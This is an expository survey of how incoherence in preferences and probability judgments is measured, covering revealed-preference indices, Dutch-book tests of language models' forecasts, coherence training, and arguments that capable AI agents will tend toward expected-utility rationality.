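1. Choose a fraction $e$ between 0 and 1, and count a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than $e$ times what the shopper spent.
2. Check whether the purchases satisfy the axiom under this narrower test.
3. Find the highest $e$ below which they always do.

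In the example, basket 2 stops counting as affordable in week 1 once $e$ is below 19/20, and the cycle disappears. The index is therefore 0.95, which is 0.05 below full consistency.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead add up the trader's gains around the cycle and divide by what the shopper spent. For purchases $x^1, \ldots, x^n$ at prices $p^1, \ldots, p^n$ that form a cycle, with $x^{n+1} = x^1$, their Money Pump Index is

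$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_k p^k \cdot (x^k - x^{k+1})}{\sum_k p^k \cdot x^k} = \frac{1 + 4}{20 + 20} = 0.125.$$

The other two indices don't use money. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest share of the purchases one must discard for the rest to satisfy the axiom. Here it is one half, since either week is consistent by itself.

*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester 2015) introduces the Swaps Index. A ranking of the options is scored by counting how many options on each menu it places above the one the person chose, then averaging these counts over all the choices. The index is the lowest score that any ranking gets. If we treat each week as a choice between the two baskets, every ranking contradicts one of the two choices by one place, so this index is also one half.

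Suppose a second shopper buys ten kilos of apples and no rice in week 1. That basket also costs 20 dollars, but it would cost only 10 in week 2.

| | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's gain in each week, in dollars | 1 and 4 | 1 and 10 |
| Shortfall of Afriat's index | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Money Pump Index | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| Houtman–Maks index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swaps Index | 0.5 | 0.5 |

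Afriat's index is the same for both shoppers because it depends on the week in the cycle when the shopper could have saved the smallest fraction of their spending. This is like repairing a cycle of preferences by giving up the preference worth a cent.

If Afriat's index falls short of 1 by $s$, there is a cycle in which the saving at every link is at least a fraction $s$ of the spending there, so the trader gains at least that fraction of the total. A shopper who can lose no more than 5 per cent of the spending on any cycle therefore has an Afriat index of at least 0.95. But a high Afriat index does not guarantee that the trader's gain is small. Echenique, Lee and Shum give a family of three-purchase cycles. In one, a shopper spends 10 cents, 10 cents and a dollar. The next basket in the cycle would have cost the same at the first two purchases but only one cent at the third. Any cut in $e$,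 however small, breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is 1. The trader nevertheless gains 99 cents on spending of 1.20 dollars, which gives a Money Pump Index of 0.825.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the interpretation of Afriat's shortfall as wasted income, which many empirical studies adopt. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a version of it, in which the shopper buys a basket that is as good as they want but pays somewhat more than necessary. In this version, some utility function explains the first shopper's purchases if we allow overspending of about 5 per cent in any week. This interpretation is coherent, but the 5 per cent figure comes from the utility function that implies the least waste, and the shopper's real one may imply much more.

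The Swaps Index distinguishes mistakes that the Houtman–Maks index treats as equal. Suppose someone ranks four dishes, which can form eleven different menus of two or more. They face each menu nine times and always choose the dish they rank highest. At the hundredth meal, with all four dishes on offer, they choose the one they rank last. The Swaps Index is 3/100. If they had chosen their second favourite instead, it would have been 1/100. The Houtman–Maks index is 1/100 in both cases, because discarding that one meal makes the remaining choices consistent.

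### How far household purchases depart from the axiom

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to the grocery records of 494 households in a Midwestern American city. The records cover food purchases at four stores from June 1991 to June 1993. The researchers grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and found that 396 households, or 80 per cent, violated the axiom at least once.

Four in five of these households, then, were irrational by a yes-or-no standard, but their violations were small. The Money Pump Index averaged about 6 per cent among the violators, or 12.80 dollars on an average monthly food bill of 213 dollars. The average shortfall in Afriat's index was between 2 and 3 per cent. The correlation between the two indices fell from 0.78 for cycles of two purchases to 0.52 for cycles of four.

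Errors in the price data could also account for the violations. The researchers used shelf prices, which leave out coupons. When they took the spread of coupon discounts as the likely size of the error, they couldn't reject rational behaviour at the 5 per cent level for any of the violations. Their test is lenient by design, but even when they cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size, it rejected rational behaviour in only about 5 per cent of the cases.

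The absence of violations would not have proved much either. When the researchers simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axiom. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions on prices, the share of possible choices that violate the axiom shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, if the number of purchases stays fixed. A high score on a test with many goods and few purchases may therefore reveal little about the shopper.

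Calculating the index for a household also requires a way to combine its cycles. With 26 periods there are about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ possible cycles, so Echenique, Lee and Shum averaged only over violations of up to four purchases. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title, proposed using the worst and the mildest cycle, both of which a computer can find quickly. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average over cycles of every length by sampling random orderings of the purchases. For the same households, this gives a mean of 0.0607, almost the same as the 0.0610 for the short cycles alone.

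Averaging has a drawback that no estimate can fix, which is that correcting a mild violation can make the score worse. A household with violations of 25 per cent and 5 per cent has an average of 15 per cent, but if it corrects the milder one, its average rises to 25 per cent. Using only the worst cycle avoids this, but then correcting the milder violation has no effect on the score, which is Staffel's problem of swamping again.

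### A standard under which loss equals distance

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, add up the losses instead. The total money pump is the most a trader can gain by reassigning the shopper's baskets to the weeks in any order. For the first shopper, it is five dollars.

They prove that this loss equals a distance from rational behaviour. Suppose the shopper wants the highest value after subtracting the price, and let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the values of the two baskets in dollars. In week 1 the shopper got $U_1 - 20$ and could have had $U_2 - 19$. In week 2 they got $U_2 - 20$ and could have had $U_1 - 16$. The value they wasted is therefore at least

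$$(U_2 - U_1 + 1) + (U_1 - U_2 + 4) = 5.$$

The values cancel, so no utility function can explain the purchases with less than five dollars of waste. Lanier and colleagues show that some utility function always achieves the minimum. Their proof uses a duality theorem about the cheapest way to match suppliers to customers, much as the proof for credences used the minimax theorem. The total money pump also equals the least the shopper could have overspent if they were maximising their total utility over all the weeks.

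But this standard is stricter than the axiom, because it requires a dollar to be worth the same to the shopper every week. Suppose someone buys ten kilos of rice at $2 a kilo one week, then loses their job and buys five kilos at $1 a kilo the next. These purchases satisfy the axiom, because ten kilos would have cost $10 in the second week and the shopper spent only $5. The total money pump is still $5, because buying five kilos in the first week and ten in the second would have cost $20 instead of $25. Few people would call this shopper irrational for buying less rice after losing their job.

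The stricter standard does remove a jump in the Money Pump Index. Suppose the first shopper's week 2 basket changes gradually from 6 kilos of apples and 7 of rice to 6.7 and 6.65. It still costs 20 dollars in week 2, but its price in week 1 rises from 19 dollars to 20.05. As the week 1 price rises to 20 dollars, the Money Pump Index falls from 0.125 to 0.1. Just above 20 dollars, the shopper can no longer afford the basket in week 1, so the violation disappears and the index drops to zero. The total money pump changes smoothly through this point and ends at 3.95 dollars.

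### Distance from expected utility

Someone can satisfy the axiom and still handle risk inconsistently. Expected utility theory requires a person to value a gamble by the utility of each payoff, weighted by its probability. Suppose a ticket that pays ten dollars if a fair coin lands heads costs two dollars, and one that pays ten dollars if it lands tails costs one dollar. Someone spends 100 dollars on 40 heads tickets and 20 tails tickets. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so Afriat's index is 1. But buying 20 heads tickets and 40 tails tickets would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for 80 dollars.

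For a risk-averse person, extra money is worth no more after a large payoff than after a small one. Someone who maximises expected utility would choose numbers of tickets at which

$$\frac{\mu_H\,u'(x_H)}{\mu_T\,u'(x_T)} = \frac{p_H}{p_T},$$

where $\mu$ is a probability, $u'(x)$ is the value of a little more money at payoff $x$, and $p$ is a price. With a fair coin and the larger payoff on heads, the left side is at most 1, but the right side is 2.

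Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how far such choices are from expected utility by how much one has to perturb the theory to fit them. One can perturb any of three things:

- beliefs, so that the buyer acts as if heads were twice as likely as tails;
- prices, so that the buyer acts as if both tickets cost the same;
- utilities, so that money is worth twice as much to the buyer after heads.

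Each of these changes a ratio in the equation by a factor of 2. Echenique, Imai and Saito prove that the three perturbations always require the same factor, which they write as $1 + e$. Their measure $e_*$ is the smallest $e$ at which one fixed utility function fits all of a person's choices, with a separate perturbation for each choice. In the example, $e_*$ is 1.

They calculated $e_*$ for 3,719 people from three experiments, each of whom divided 25 budgets between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The medians were between 2.1 and 2.7, so a typical participant's odds would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 3 in at least one choice. Participants with a perfect Afriat index varied as much in $e_*$ as everyone else, so consistent preferences over baskets are a poor guide to consistency about risk.

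The most distorted choice determines $e_*$, and the available prices limit how large it can be. In one experiment, 172 people have the same score, 3.59, because of a single budget in which one account cost 4.6 times as much as the other. Dropping each person's one or two worst choices did not change the general pattern. When Echenique, Imai and Saito allowed for people misperceiving prices, they could reject expected utility for at most 30 per cent of the participants in any experiment.

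$e_*$ can also be large when the buyer wastes very little. If the buyer had bought 40 heads tickets and 39 tails tickets, swapping the two numbers would have saved only one dollar out of 119, but $e_*$ would still be 1 because it depends on which payoff is larger, not on the size of the difference.

Another approach applies Afriat's method of shrinking budgets to stricter theories. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) calculates these efficiency scores for a series of standards, from having any utility function at all up to expected utility. When Echenique, Imai and Saito compared $e_*$ with an earlier budget-based score for expected utility, the two were strongly correlated but led to opposite conclusions about many individuals.

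### Where the likeness to credences fails

For unconditional credences, the theorem gives a matching distance for every limit on the stakes. No comparable theorem covers the indices for preferences. The total money pump has a matching distance, but only under the stricter standard. The Houtman–Maks index counts purchases, the Swaps Index counts places in a ranking, and $e_*$ is a factor by which beliefs, prices or utilities are wrong, so none of these three measures an amount that a trader could take.

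Some departures from expected utility also need not lead to a loss. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima, and still has none if the Oslo job comes with a 100-dollar bonus. Their preferences are incomplete, because if they were indifferent between the two jobs, the bonus would make them prefer Oslo. They could lose the bonus by trading Oslo with the bonus for Lima, and then Lima for Oslo without it. But they can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up. Similarly, a gap between a bettor's buying and selling prices isn't enough for an opponent to exploit them. Gustafsson, however, argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility, including completeness.

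Purchase data can't distinguish this case from real inconsistency. A shopper who finds two baskets incomparable and picks one arbitrarily each week can produce the same records as a shopper whose preferences form a cycle, and all four indices will then give both shoppers the same scores.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) comes closest to treating beliefs and preferences in the same way. It proposes grading and training language models with penalties based on theorems that give the exact conditions under which some probability distribution, utility function or both can explain a set of answers. A model with a penalty of zero has passed every test of that kind of rationality that could be run on the same answers. This method requires no record of correct answers, but the beliefs or goals that explain the model's answers could still be terrible.

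His three penalties have different units. For credences he uses the neutral/sum rate, which is a guaranteed loss. For purchases he uses the shortfall in Afriat's index, which he prefers to the money pump indices because they can jump when choices change slightly. A tie can make the shortfall zero even when the axiom fails, but he proves that ties have probability zero if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

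For choices under uncertainty, he rejects $e_*$ because it stays constant over wide ranges of choices and then jumps. His own penalty disregards proportionally small differences between payoffs. Suppose a buyer who hasn't been told that a coin is fair buys two kinds of ticket on it, then buys again with the prices swapped. Each time, the buyer takes 40 of the more expensive ticket and 20 of the cheaper one. No single belief about the coin explains both purchases, and the penalty is 0.5. With 40 and 39 tickets, it is only 0.025. Apart from ties, all three penalties are zero exactly when the answers are consistent, but a penalty of 0.05 on one scale has no fixed equivalent on another.

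## How incoherent are language models and people when measured this way?

A language model will give a probability for almost any event, so researchers can look for Dutch books in its answers without placing a bet. Andrews and Sarkar did this with 365,100 answers from 15 models about stock returns. They measured incoherence with the neutral/sum rate, the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per dollar of total stakes.

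The test used two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the model received the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's scaled return had to fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. Combining the ranges in every way gives fourteen events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. The model gave each event a probability in a separate session, without access to its other answers.

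In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The first two add up to 0.7833. An opponent can buy a bet on each separate range from the model and sell the model a bet on the combined range, with a stake of a third of a dollar on each bet. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the opponent keeps about 1.1 cents, a third of the 3.34-cent gap for one-dollar bets. The smallest change that makes the answers coherent moves each of the three by 0.011, which equals the opponent's profit in dollars.

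The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average rate of 0.002. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199. Since the rate equals the maximum distance to coherence, making Mistral's answers for a stock-day coherent required changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points, on average. Rounding can't explain even the lowest average, because the models answered to four decimals, and rounding to four decimals can produce a rate of at most 0.00005. The rate for GPT-OSS-120B also varied a lot between stock-days. It was below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

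More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between the rate and the Brier score was 0.91, although the Brier scores covered a much narrower range than the rates did, from 0.197 to 0.216. With only 100 stock-days, 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in coherence, but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy.

The correlation doesn't show that coherence makes a model accurate. A model that was certain every share would rise by exactly 150 per cent tomorrow would be perfectly coherent. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the test dates. Any that had memorised the actual returns would score well on both measures, which could inflate the correlation.

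### What changes a model's rate

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B whenever they varied the questions or the prompt, so about 95 per cent of the answers come from that one model. When they added sixteen joint events, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest", the rate rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's rate in the basic test.

Adding questions cannot lower the rate, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were connected. In the linked sets, four joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events, so the model had one more sum to get right. The rate was about 0.001 higher for these sets. For events on two different days, the difference was about 0.002.

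The wording of the prompt also affected the rate. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the rate, but instructing it to make those counts itself raised the rate considerably. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. The extra facts may have been useful for forecasting, but the model didn't apply them evenly across the fourteen questions.

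Irrelevant remarks could raise the rate tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven short notes from an imaginary user, and most of them, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest effects came from an expression of optimism and from a guess of around 70 per cent by someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting. The guess may pull every answer towards 0.7, which would make the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to more than 1.

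Randomness explains little of this. Across five repeats of each question, 95 per cent of the answers were the same every time, and averaging the five helped only modestly. Asking all fourteen questions in a single prompt helped much more, bringing the rate down to about the level that rounding would produce.

Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with questions about politics, business and sport. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules: the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must sum to 1, a stronger claim can't be more probable than a weaker one, and two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability. When the questions were asked in separate chats, all three models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios in almost every category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a Democrat a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and a non-Democrat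 55 per cent. It also gave Russia a 60 per cent chance of controlling at least 70 per cent of the Donbass by a certain date, but an 80 per cent chance of controlling at least 75 per cent of it by then.

When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in one chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 per cent, and Gemma-4-31B failed in only one of the 30 scenarios. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but do not keep the same set of beliefs from one chat to the next. The single-chat result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has just answered 0.5 can get the answer for the negation by subtraction, whether or not its first answer reflected a stable belief.

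They counted violations without measuring their severity, because an opponent can multiply any sure loss by raising the stakes. Dividing the loss by the total stakes removes that difficulty and shows differences that the count leaves out. Gemini's answers about the election guarantee an opponent 2.5 cents per dollar of total stakes, while its answers about the Donbass guarantee ten. A difference of one percentage point between two wordings also counts as a violation, so some of the violations may be very slight. At least one pair of wordings wasn't quite equivalent, because a court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down.

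None of these tests involves real bets. A model that states a probability of 0.4 hasn't agreed to buy or sell a bet at that price. Andrews and Sarkar therefore present their rate as a property of a model's answers, which may or may not reflect anything worth calling its beliefs.

### Forecasts of real events

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested language models from 2024, with different styles of prompt, against ten consistency rules for forecasts. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, generated 1,000 more from news articles, and used these to build groups of logically related questions. They tested most of the forecasters on about 5,000 groups.

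Their measure is the profit a trader could guarantee, with no cap on the stakes, from an automated market maker that posted the forecasts and used the logarithmic rule. For unconditional questions, this profit equals the degree of incoherence under that rule. The table compares it with the neutral/sum rate.

| Probabilities of a proposition and its negation | Neutral/sum rate | Profit under the logarithmic rule |
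|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

The logarithmic rule gives very little weight to small discrepancies, and more weight to discrepancies between probabilities near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues wanted both features, the first because forecasters are never perfectly consistent from one run to the next. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Andrews and Sarkar.

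A group of answers counted as a failure if the profit was at least 0.01, the level of the middle row. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each of five checks. It also shows how closely the average profit on each check tracked the Brier score across all the forecasters.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
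|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One claim implies another | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "P and Q" against P and Q | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P and Q" against P and "Q given P" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The correlations are more interesting, because they suggest a way to judge forecasts years before anyone knows the outcomes. But they vary widely between checks, and for negation the sign differs between the two sets of questions. With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the relationship may be due to better models doing better at everything.

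Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing the incoherence. Their program gives GPT-4o mini a question and a related one, computes the coherent probabilities that earn the guaranteed profit, and keeps the new probability for the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule the program enforced, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

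The theorem that coherent credences can beat incoherent ones in every world does not guarantee a better result than this, because it concerns the total score for all the questions in the group, and the program keeps only one answer. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The repaired probabilities are about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the answer about the claim gets worse, while the answer about its negation gets better by slightly more. The guaranteed gain is also only 0.01 in total, which ordinary forecasting errors can easily obscure.

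### What incoherence can prove about calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Testing this normally requires a record of what happened. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much can be proved about a forecaster's calibration from its incoherence alone.

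It can't prove anything just from a model contradicting itself, even if the model does so every time. Suppose A is true in half of all cases, and a model answers two questions about each case as follows.

| | A true | A false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of not-A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The answers in both columns are badly incoherent, and an opponent who sees them can take 25 cents per dollar of total stakes in either case. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated on each question. A is true whenever the model gives it a probability of 1, and false whenever the model gives it a probability of 0. The model always gives not-A a probability of 0.5, and not-A is true half the time. Conversely, a model whose answers are always coherent may be badly miscalibrated.

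Averages, however, can reveal miscalibration. If a model is calibrated on a question, its average answer equals the frequency of the event, and the frequencies of A and not-A have to sum to 1. So if its average answer to each question is 0.8, it can't be calibrated on both, and the two calibration errors must average at least 0.3. The answers alone don't show how the error is split, because the model could be perfectly calibrated on one question and off by 0.6 on the other.

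Kato can prove more from the answers by letting the opponent's stake on each question depend on the model's answer to it. With two cases added to the example, the four pairs of answers for A and not-A are (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), all equally common. The average answers are now coherent. But if the model is always right about A, then not-A is always true when the model gives it 0.75 and never true when the model gives it 0.25. Each of those two answers is off by 0.25 and occurs a quarter of the time, so the calibration error is 1/8 on not-A and zero on A, or 1/16 on average. Kato proves that no pattern of outcomes makes this average smaller. The average distance to coherence for the same answers is 3/16, so reporting that distance as the calibration error would claim three times as much error as can be proved from the answers.

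A tiny change in the model's answers can change this bound a lot. In the example with two cases, suppose the model gives not-A a probability of 0.501 when A is true and 0.499 when A is false. The answers now distinguish the two cases, so the bound jumps from zero to just over 0.25. Rounding the answers to two decimals returns it to zero. To avoid such jumps, Kato allows only stakes that change gradually with the answer, which gives a stable lower bound.

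Kato then tested four text classifiers on two public data sets by asking whether each text did or didn't belong to various categories. The lower bounds on the calibration error were positive in all seven pairings that went beyond a pilot, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. The highest bound means that the model's calibration errors, averaged over the questions with fixed weights, came to at least 19 percentage points. Kato established this without using any correct labels. A bound of zero would not have shown that a classifier was well calibrated.

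### Training models to be coherent

Dragonevskiy argues that language models contradict themselves partly because of how developers train them. Suppose two equally prolific authors wrote the training text, one always asserting a certain claim and the other always denying it, and each tends to write in their own style. The probability that the first author wrote a passage is $(1+\rho)/2$ if it is in that author's usual style and $(1-\rho)/2$ if it is in the other's, where $\rho$ measures how strongly style predicts author. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim one of those two probabilities, depending on the style of the question, and more text or a larger model wouldn't change that.

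According to the theorem, an opponent can then guarantee a profit of $\rho$, but the correct figure under Dragonevskiy's own definitions is $\rho/2$. The opponent bets one dollar in each style, so the stakes total two dollars, while the definition caps them at one. If $\rho$ is 0.6, for example, the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the opponent gains 60 cents on two dollars of stakes, or 30 cents per dollar. The nearest consistent answer is 0.5 in both styles, which is also 0.3 from each probability. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because their penalties include the missing factor of one half.

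It's also debatable whether such a model is making a mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing the imagined text. The two answers conflict only if a user takes both as the model's credence in the claim. Dragonevskiy accepts that the problem is a mismatch between predicting text and answering questions.

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and planned to abandon the project if the typical rate within a single question format was below 0.05. It was at most 0.024 for every model. Larger contradictions appeared only in a later analysis, which compared answers to the same question asked as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The guaranteed profit from betting across the two formats averaged 0.15 per dollar for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.06 for the largest. The largest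 was almost fully coherent about capital cities, but its typical rate was 0.43 for comparing the heights of mountains and 0.48 for comparing the lengths of rivers. The highest possible rate for a pair of bets is 0.5, so the model was often almost certain of contradictory answers.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the opponent's best profit from bets on a statement and its negation, and from bets on the same statement in two formats. The incoherence about negations nearly vanished, but half of the runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed models gave every statement a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but useless. Others gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

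The fix was to add a Brier penalty on statements known to be true or false, and on their negations. Eight of ten new runs were stable. The table shows the effect of each of the two penalties separately.

| Guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes | Before training | Trained on facts only | Facts and Brier penalty | Facts and both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
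| Two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Training on facts alone made the model slightly less coherent. The Brier penalty accounts for a good part of the improvement on negations, since a model that learns that a statement is true also learns that its negation is false. But only the betting penalty reduced contradictions between formats, and it did so without reducing accuracy. The models trained with both penalties got 85 per cent of new factual questions right, compared with 83 per cent for those trained on facts only.

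The improvement also spread to bets that weren't in the training. The trained model was more coherent than the untrained one on chains such as "A is larger than B, B is larger than C". In Phi-3.5, a model from another family, the training carried over to a new wording of negation, though not perfectly. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the calculated opponent with a small neural network that had to choose between genuine Dutch books and decoys that couldn't guarantee a profit. The network learned, without labels, to put 75 per cent of its money on the genuine ones, and the model it trained was about as coherent as the one trained against the calculated opponent.

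Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were less stable. One of four runs collapsed. Four later runs with other settings all succeeded, but four is too few to settle the matter. A more basic problem is that the model looked highly coherent before any training because it was close to certain about almost everything, even though some questions concerned invented people and places, for which Dragonevskiy considers 0.5 the honest answer. A model that gives every statement a probability near 0 or 1 will pass many of these tests easily, because it only has to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the same answer to a paraphrase. Dragonevskiy calls this "confident degeneration" and warns that some of the apparent gain in coherence from smaller to larger models is really a gain in confidence. The pattern isn't universal, since SmolLM3, a model from a different developer, was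 much more confident about real things than invented ones.

Training a model for accuracy can also make it more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 result by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also did better on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

### People and markets

Psychologists have long known that people's probability judgments are incoherent. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) analysed nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people gave for the 2008 American presidential election. They measured how far each person's estimates were from the nearest coherent set, gave less weight to people whose estimates were further away, and found the coherent probabilities that best fitted everyone's weighted estimates. These probabilities were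 more accurate than a plain average.

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked forecasters extra questions purely to test their coherence. Adjusting each person's answers to make them coherent, then giving more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent, improved on the plain average by up to 30 per cent. Extra questions help to identify people who say "50 per cent" when they mean "I don't know". Their answers look coherent for an event and its negation, but not for three outcomes of which only one can happen.

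These studies use incoherence as a sign of ignorance or carelessness, but they don't show that it leaves people worse off. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) looked for evidence that it does and found very little. This is less surprising given that few people ever post prices at which anyone may trade.

Prediction markets do post such prices, and traders exploit them. On Polymarket, people trade shares that pay one dollar if a given outcome occurs, so a trader can guarantee a profit by buying one share in every possible outcome when the total cost is less than a dollar. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched the platform's trading records for such profits within single markets and between logically related ones. They estimate that traders made about 40 million dollars this way.

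That total depends on how much people traded as well as on how far the prices were from coherent, so it isn't a degree of incoherence. It also doesn't show that any individual trader was incoherent. Two people, like the husband and wife who disagree about rain, can each have coherent credences and still offer a pair of prices that a third person can exploit.

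## Do these results support the argument that capable AI agents will be coherent?

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to be coherent because incoherence would cost them resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicted that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to approximate the rational agents of economic theory. His case, which he set out in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, comes down to three claims:

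1. An agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility will, in some situations, give up resources and get nothing it values in return.
2. A capable agent will not do that.
3. A capable agent will therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility, which takes both coherent credences and consistent preferences.

In his example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It keeps driving round the three cities, wasting time and energy even when no opponent is exploiting it. Markets and evolution, he says, put pressure only on faults that competitors are exploiting now. An AI that could rewrite itself would look for every fault that anyone might exploit, and would remove each one unless the repair took too many resources.

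Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes a similar argument using the example of a hospital administrator who has 100 million dollars and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no single price per life fits his decisions about which treatments to fund, he could have saved more lives by moving money from one treatment to another. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and expects a capable AI to look coherent to us "at least approximately".

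So the argument needs a graded version, and there are two claims it might rely on:

- An agent that is nearly coherent can lose only a little.
- An agent that can lose only a little is nearly coherent.

The argument relies on the second, because it infers coherence from the absence of losses. The administrator's case shows that the first can hold when the second fails. Suppose the most expensive treatment he funds costs 505,000 dollars per life, and the cheapest one he turns down costs 500,000. Moving money between treatments could save at most 1 per cent more lives, so nearly consistent prices guarantee that he wastes little. Now suppose he spends 99 million dollars at 500,000 per life, which saves 198 people, and spends the last million on a liver transplant for one child. He saves 199 people when he could have saved 200, a loss of only half a per cent, even though he paid twice as much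 for one life as for each of the others.

For unconditional credences, the second claim is exactly true if the opponent can make every bet and we divide the loss by the total stakes. The largest loss then equals the maximum distance to coherence. The claim is weaker for conditional credences, since a large error about an unlikely condition causes only a small loss, and it fails if the opponent can combine only a few propositions at a time. The argument also starts from an agent's actual losses, and an agent that has never met a skilled opponent may have lost nothing.

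### How much incoherence is worth removing

The first graded claim weakens the argument, because if small faults cause only small losses, an agent has little reason to remove them. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh illustrate this in *AI prediction case study 5* with human shoppers, who fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but rarely lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. They say that an AI that could be exploited only for small amounts would be under only weak pressure to become fully rational.

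An agent would stop reducing its incoherence when the next reduction would cost more than it saved. Suppose that, before its credences next change, an agent will make bets with total stakes of a million dollars, and that on 1 per cent of those stakes it will face an opponent who finds the best Dutch book. If its maximum distance to coherence is 0.1, it can expect to lose up to 1,000 dollars to such opponents. Suppose also that each halving of the distance costs ten dollars of computation. The first halving saves up to 500 dollars. After six halvings the distance is about 0.0016, and a seventh would save less than eight dollars, so the agent stops.

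In general, let $V$ be the total stakes, $q$ the share of them on which such an opponent appears, and $k$ the cost of halving the distance $d$. The agent stops once

$$d < \frac{2k}{qV}.$$

An agent with ten times the stakes will tolerate only a tenth of the incoherence. This supports Omohundro's argument to the extent that capable AI systems will control a lot of resources. But if skilled opponents appear on only 0.01 per cent of the stakes in the example, halving the distance for the first time would save only five dollars, so the agent would leave it at 0.1. Each further halving may also cost more as the remaining faults become harder to find. Opponents face the same calculation, because they won't spend 50 dollars searching for bets that win 30.

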